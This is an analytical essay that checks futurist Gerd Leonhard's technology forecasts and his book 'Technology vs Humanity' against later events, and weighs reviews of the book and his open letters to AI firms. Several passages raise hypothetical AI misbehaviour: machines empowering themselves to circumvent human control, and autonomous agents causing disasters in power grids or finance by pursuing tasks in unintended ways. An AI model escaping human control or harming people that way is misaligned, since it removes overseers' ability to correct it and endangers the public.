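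Digital advertising, streaming and machine translation were all growing when he made these forecasts, so he had spotted real trends. He went wrong when he added a date or insisted that only one route would work. One of his favourite comparisons may be partly to blame. Leonhard (2021) wrote that thirty ordinary steps take you across a hall, while thirty steps that keep doubling take you around the globe 26 times. The arithmetic is right, and he used it to show that change arrives sooner than people expect, but the same post celebrated "music like water", which had arrived years late.

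He sometimes opens a talk with old footage of the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, according to Raconteur's *smart observations about the future*. In the clip, Clarke says that a forecast that sounds reasonable will soon look timid, and that a perfectly accurate one would be laughed at. It's a good opening, and it also protects the speaker, because anyone who finds him far-fetched has just heard Clarke say that accurate predictions sound absurd.

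On the front page of Gerd.TV, Leonhard gives a "72% likelihood" that the United States and Europe "are heading towards a serious conflict" by 2030 over AI and transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Giving probabilities is a good habit in a forecaster, because over many forecasts anyone can check whether the things given 72 per cent happened about 72 per cent of the time. This check requires each forecast to describe an event that clearly happens or doesn't. It is unclear whether a trade dispute over AI rules would count as a serious conflict, and the two sides could be "heading towards" one for decades.

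## What does he say about technology and humanity, and how well has it held up?

Leonhard names transhumanism as one possible cause of a conflict between the United States and Europe. He had already argued against it at length in "Technology vs. Humanity", which was published in September 2016 and was available in 11 languages by 2019. He said in *Interview with Gerd Leonhard and his New Book TECHNOLOGY vs. HUMANITY* (2016) that he meant the combative title "more as a provocation than a warning or a prediction". He thought people and technology still worked well together, and he wanted that to continue as technology grew more powerful.

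### Megashifts and androrithms

*Technology vs Humanity* starts from the claim that two decades of technology will now change humanity more than the last three centuries did. Leonhard argues that this is because technology improves by doubling and is moving from the world around us into our bodies, through wearable devices, implants and gene editing. In his guide to the book, *Explore the key messages in Gerd Leonhard’s book ‘Technology vs Humanity’* (2017), he puts 2016 at "4" on the doubling curve. Nobody would notice a doubling from 0.001 to 0.002, but five doublings from 4 lead to 128, which he expected to take about ten years.

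It is unclear what the 4 measures. An exponential curve also has no pivot point. It grows by the same proportion over every equal interval, so a speaker in 1996 could just as well have claimed to be at "4". The 300 years before 2016 brought vaccines, electricity and the move from farms to cities, and life expectancy more than doubled. AI may still bring more change than that by 2036, but this would be much harder than the slogan suggests.

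Leonhard calls the changes megashifts. Each one transforms many industries at once, and they reinforce one another. The book lists ten, and the guide expands the list to 13. Medicine shows how they combine. A doctor's notes become data (datafication), software uses the data to predict illness (anticipation), and an app takes over part of the check-up (automation). Costs fall and more people get care. But if an insurer then decides to pay only for the app, a patient who wants to see a doctor, or to keep her health records out of the cloud, has to pay extra. Leonhard calls this mixture HellVen, because the same change can be heaven for some people and hell for others.

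Leonhard contrasts algorithms with androrithms, human qualities such as empathy, compassion and creativity, but also mystery, mistakes and secrets. He wants society to invest as much in these as in technology. His standard example was that a computer could win at chess or Go but couldn't understand a two-year-old. That example has aged badly, now that ordinary people chat with computers every day. He could still reply that a machine only simulates empathy, and talking to the machine wouldn't settle whether he was right.

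### Embracing technology without becoming it

Leonhard argues that people should embrace technology but not become it. He told his interviewer that people who try to transcend humanity would be "downgraded not upgraded". He supports gene editing against cancer, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, but opposes using it to program babies. He is happy to use translation software, but wants schools to keep teaching languages.

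The line is hard to draw, since a vaccine gives a healthy person a resistance she wasn't born with, and hardly anyone thinks it makes her less human. Leonhard is more persuasive about the pressure to accept augmentation. Once some people can connect their brains to the internet, others may have no real choice, because employers could make an implant a condition of the job, which he calls "wired or fired". In *Five new human rights for the Digital Age*, Leonhard (2017) therefore proposed rights to stay unaugmented, to be inefficient, to disconnect, to remain anonymous, and to employ people instead of machines. To protect the last of these, he suggested tax credits for companies that keep people on, or a tax on heavy automation to fund retraining.

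The book also contains 15 "Shall Nots". *The 15 “We shall not” statements from my latest book* (Leonhard, 2019) reprints them with links to recent news. One reads, "We shall not empower machines to empower themselves, and thereby circumvent human control." That was far-sighted in 2016, and AI companies now openly discuss systems that improve themselves. Another is, "We shall not demand or stipulate that humans should also be exponential in nature," which no court could enforce. Leonhard concedes that some rules may be simplistic, impractical or utopian, and offers them only to start a discussion.

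At least one of his rules conflicts with his own talks. The thirteenth is that we shall not require robots to make moral decisions or equip them to challenge ours. *AI ethics and the fate of humanity* (2016), a report from the government agency IMDA, describes a 2016 talk in Singapore where he showed a screenshot of someone telling a phone assistant, "I am going to jump off a bridge and die." The assistant replies that it has found four bridges nearby. Leonhard's point was that technology has no ethics. But the obvious remedy is an assistant that challenges the user's decision, which his rule forbids.

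### Two cheers from a transhumanist

David Wood hosted Leonhard at a London Futurists meeting in September 2016 and reviewed the book on his blog, dw2, a few days later. In *Two cheers for “Technology vs. Humanity”* (2016), he praised the book's examples of accelerating change and, more strongly, its argument that we should weigh each technology before adopting it. He also liked Leonhard's idea of a "Humanity Protection Agency" modelled on environmental protection agencies. But he thought the book was too kind to human nature and too dismissive of how technology could improve it.

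Wood, a transhumanist, thinks our flaws "should terrify us". He argues that short-sightedness and tribalism did less damage when people lived in small groups, but now hinder efforts to deal with climate change. He wants to explore drugs or devices that could make people wiser and more compassionate. Leonhard's tenth Shall Not opposes removing human flaws, but only when this is done "just to make a better fit with technology". The two might therefore agree about a drug that reduced cruelty, but they would disagree about most other things. Leonhard called transhumanism a "lemming-like rush" and the scariest option available. Wood replied that at least half of the eight clauses in the Transhumanist Declaration deal with the drawbacks of using technology uncritically.

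He also compared Leonhard with the opponents of in-vitro fertilisation in the 1970s, who feared for the humanity of "test-tube babies" who turned out to be ordinary children. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting disgust, and it weakens Leonhard's view that growing a baby in an artificial womb would be "utterly dehumanising". It works less well against his worry about implants, because someone without an implant might lose a job to someone who has one, while nobody loses a job for having been conceived without IVF. The Declaration favours letting people make their own choices about enhancement, and Leonhard's best argument is that those choices wouldn't stay free.

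Wood found many sweeping claims and factual errors in the book, and guessed that Leonhard had rushed it. The two had discussed their disagreement at the London meeting. Leonhard doesn't mention the review in his guide, which he updated the following February, but the guide is milder than the book. He objects in the guide to the "automatic assumption" that we already know humanity's limits and ought to dismantle them.

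IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, published a far warmer review. "I loved this book," its reviewer wrote, while noting that the prose consists mainly of rhetorical questions and isn't meant to provide answers. According to an editor's note, Leonhard was about to give a keynote at the association's congress in Brussels, so the praise also served as publicity for the event. Akman's academic review, *Gerd Leonhard (2020). Technology vs Humanity* (2025), is independent but mostly summarises the Turkish edition chapter by chapter, which leaves Wood's as the only one of the three reviews that tests the argument.

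### Letters to his own clients

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a body meant to make AI benefit people and society. Leonhard wrote its founders an open letter, which Wired's British site published on 26 October. He welcomed the partnership but complained that the companies had become more powerful than oil companies or banks, with "little oversight" of what they did with their data. He also mentioned his newly published book.

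Leonhard revised the letter in January 2017, after Apple joined the partnership. In *Open letter to the Partnership on AI (take 2)*, he asked the companies to accept responsibility for the consequences of their inventions and to explain how they would make sure that AI served people. He asked for their position on transhumanism and whether they would give up serious profits if a project might do too much harm. He also asked them to consider what they should not automate, and ended by calling for a "global bill of rights".

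These are reasonable questions, but a company could answer all of them with a reassuring statement. Leonhard didn't ask for outside inspections, a deadline or a ban on any particular product. Instead, he warned of machines with "an IQ of 50,000", which is meaningless because an IQ score only ranks a person against other people.

In the second letter, Leonhard discloses that over the previous ten years he had given "keynote speeches and talks for almost all of the companies addressed". He deserves credit for saying so and for criticising clients in public. But in "Technology vs. Humanity" he argues that those who "fund, create, and sell exponential technologies" are unlikely to want to curb them, and a speaker who depends on technology companies for some of his fees has a weaker version of the same problem. He can safely warn about technology in general, because a warning makes for a lively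 conference, but calling for a ban on a specific client's product might lose him bookings. Lawless's *Staying Human in the Face of Limitless Technology* shows how comfortable this arrangement can be. The data company NetApp had its vice-president of brand interview Leonhard about the ethical responsibilities of technology companies, and published the interview on its own site.

Nothing suggests that a fee changed his opinion on any particular question. The size of his fees and the share of his income that comes from technology companies are unknown. This conflict of interest is a reason to give his specific criticisms more weight than his general ones, because the specific ones could lose him income.

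In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. Leonhard linked to the letter on his blog and quoted its best-known paragraph, which asks whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The post shows that he wanted people to read the letter, but he doesn't say there that he signed it.

### What he thinks now

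By the autumn of 2026 his tone had changed. In *Gerd Leonhard's New Keynote on the AI Emergency Insights*, Leonhard (2026) wrote that safety is "simply not the top priority" of the leading AI labs in any country. He argued that their priority is to dominate the market and that they will not regulate themselves. A decade earlier he had addressed such companies as possible stewards of humanity, although the book was already more sceptical.

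He had given a slightly different account two weeks earlier, in a debate on the Indian channel CNN-News18 that he summarised in *Gerd Leonhard on CNNNews18 India* (2026). He said that one serious accident would doom a lab's share price, and that this made security "an existential issue for their survival". The two statements are consistent if the labs work hard to avoid accidents that people could trace to them, but less hard to avoid harms that build up slowly across society.

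On 3 October, Leonhard (2026) wrote in *Gerd Leonhard Humanity Technology Where We Stand on AI* that giving autonomous agents authority over power grids, financial systems or weapons is "the peak of confusion". He says intelligence is about solving problems, while consciousness is about feeling, sensing and being, and he thinks it is a mistake to expect one to lead to the other. He states this as a fact, although scientists and philosophers still disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. His worry about power grids doesn't depend on this claim, because an agent can cut off a city's power whether or not it is conscious.

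Leonhard also wants a much larger share of investment to go into preparing people, by restructuring work, improving education and establishing "basic capital". Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains that under basic capital the government gives everyone assets, such as shares in an index fund, whereas under the better-known basic income it gives them cash. If those assets included shares in AI companies, citizens would own part of the AI that does the work. The tax credits and robot taxes Leonhard proposed in 2016 would have slowed automation down, whereas basic capital would let it go ahead and spread the proceeds.

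The danger he stresses has also changed. In 2016 it was mostly that people would merge with machines or behave like them. In an undated interview with The Sustainabilist, he called becoming "too much like the machines" the more realistic threat, and thought intuition, imagination and empathy would stay hard for computers for another 30 years. He now worries more about agents that act on their own and make catastrophic mistakes. In his guide to the book he was "90% positive and 10% worried". He still says he is "not a doomer", but in the same week as the debate, Leonhard (2026) used *Must-Read* to recommend a post on how too much AI will lead to "humanity's demise", calling it "very astute".

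He accuses the labs of "doom marketing", and the accusation has some merit. The page where he makes it is also an advertisement, since its title announces the AI emergency as a new keynote topic.

### When would a machine match a human brain?

Leonhard has predicted several times when machines will match the human brain. *Meet me in Malta tonight* (Leonhard, 2016) quotes a Malta Independent report from that January, in which he said that machines would have the power of a human brain by 2025 and of the whole world's population by 2051. In Singapore a few months later, he said that AI would start to exceed the human brain within seven years, or by 2023. *My comments on Artificial Intelligence and digital transformation* (Leonhard, 2016) records that he told the Telegraph the same in July, but limited the prediction to "technical capabilities" and excluded emotional intelligence. He expected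 a computer with the brainpower of a million people five years later, and one matching all of humanity in 2050.

These dates don't fit his theory. To go from one brain to a million in five years, computers would have to double in power every three months. To go from a million to about ten billion in the following 22 years, they would need to double only about every 20 months. Progress would therefore slow sharply just after machines overtook us, although Leonhard argues everywhere else that it speeds up.

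Whether the forecast has held up also depends on what he means by brainpower. His guide credits the brain with ten quadrillion calculations per second. Japan's K computer had roughly reached that speed in 2011, so by this measure the forecast had come true before he made it. Yet in Singapore he said that the most advanced computer had only the capacity of a cricket's brain. *Why the Singularity is certain to happen in my own lifetime*, an essay he wrote at 56 (in about 2017), defines the Singularity as the moment when computers overtake human brains in computing power, and puts it 12 to 25 years away, between about 2029 and 2042.

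His prediction holds up better if he meant what a machine can do. By 2025 AI could write software, pass professional exams and discuss almost any subject, sooner than many experts in 2016 would have expected. It still failed at some things that most people find easy. He was right that machines would rival people at much mental work by the mid-2020s, but he never gave a test for when they had matched a brain.

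### Marking his own forecasts

In 2026 Leonhard used AI tools to review his old predictions. *Technology vs Humanity Gerd Leonhard Reality Check, 10 years* (Leonhard, 2026) covers the book, and *Gerd Leonhard Keynote Mercedes Benz 2016 Audit Review* (Leonhard, 2026) covers a talk for the carmaker's van division. He published several of his misses, which few speakers do. He also warned that the tools often confused his own forecasts with ones he had quoted from other people, and told readers to treat the results for the book as "at least partly obfuscated". This is a real problem because the book includes other people's forecasts. Akman mentions, for example, that the chapter on automation ends with a 2013 study projecting that nearly half of all jobs could be automated within 20 years.

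The tools gave their highest grade, "major yes", to a forecast that AI would routinely outpace human scientists. They cited the 2024 Nobel Prizes, which are poor evidence because they honoured people for building tools. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, largely for work on neural networks from the 1980s. Half of the chemistry prize went to David Baker for designing proteins, and the other half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Better evidence came in 2026, when AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. But experiments and clinical trials still largely determine how fast laboratory science moves, so the forecast is right for some fields and early for others.

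The review gave another "major yes" to Leonhard's prediction of "HelloMe", a digital copy of a person that would imitate their conversation, emotions and thoughts by 2022. It calls this "spot on", but its examples are products on sale in 2026. ChatGPT, which introduced most people to fluent chatbots, came out only at the end of November 2022. Leonhard predicted the product correctly but probably expected it a few years too early.

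One forecast was that brain implants would start spreading around the world by 2024. The tools' rating was "not really", since implants remain medical devices for people who have lost movement or speech. Their count of people in trials of Neuralink's implant was a little over 12. This forecast does seem to be Leonhard's own, because in his guide he expected direct links between brains and the internet, through wearables or implants, "within 5-8 years". It matters more than the other misses because so much of the book is about people merging with machines.

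The book review also marks down a forecast that automation would force at least 12 countries to adopt a universal basic income. The campaign group Equal Right wants more funds that pay every citizen, and in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* it gives two examples, in Alaska and the Marshall Islands. Only the Marshall Islands is a country. Alaska's payments began in 1982 and come from oil wealth, so automation did not prompt them. Epoch AI still lists basic income among proposals.

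At the Mercedes event in September 2016, Leonhard said that within five to seven years (2021 to 2023) people might never drive a car without a computer driving for them. The tools rated this a partial hit, citing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in driverless taxis. These taxis are a real industry, but they account for a tiny part of all car journeys, and most drivers still drive themselves. His predictions about batteries were further off. In the Singularity essay, he fully expected that in about five years a cheap electric car would go more than 1,000 miles on one charge and a phone would run for a month, but neither happened.

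Leonhard's predictions about software have held up better than his predictions about things that have to be manufactured, insured or surgically implanted. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), who made dated predictions in 2018 and promised to track them for 32 years, argues that many forecasters wrongly assume one kind of change will happen as fast as another, when each moves at its own speed for its own reasons. Leonhard puts chips, batteries, cars and implants on the same doubling curve. A company can send a better chatbot to millions of people overnight, but a brain implant needs a surgeon and a regulator's approval for each new use.

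His boldest recent forecast is easier to check because it has a deadline. In the CNN-News18 debate on 14 September 2026, he said he expected an AI system to cause a disaster within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, by pursuing its task in a way nobody intended. His examples were a financial meltdown, an air traffic control crash and the failure of an energy grid.
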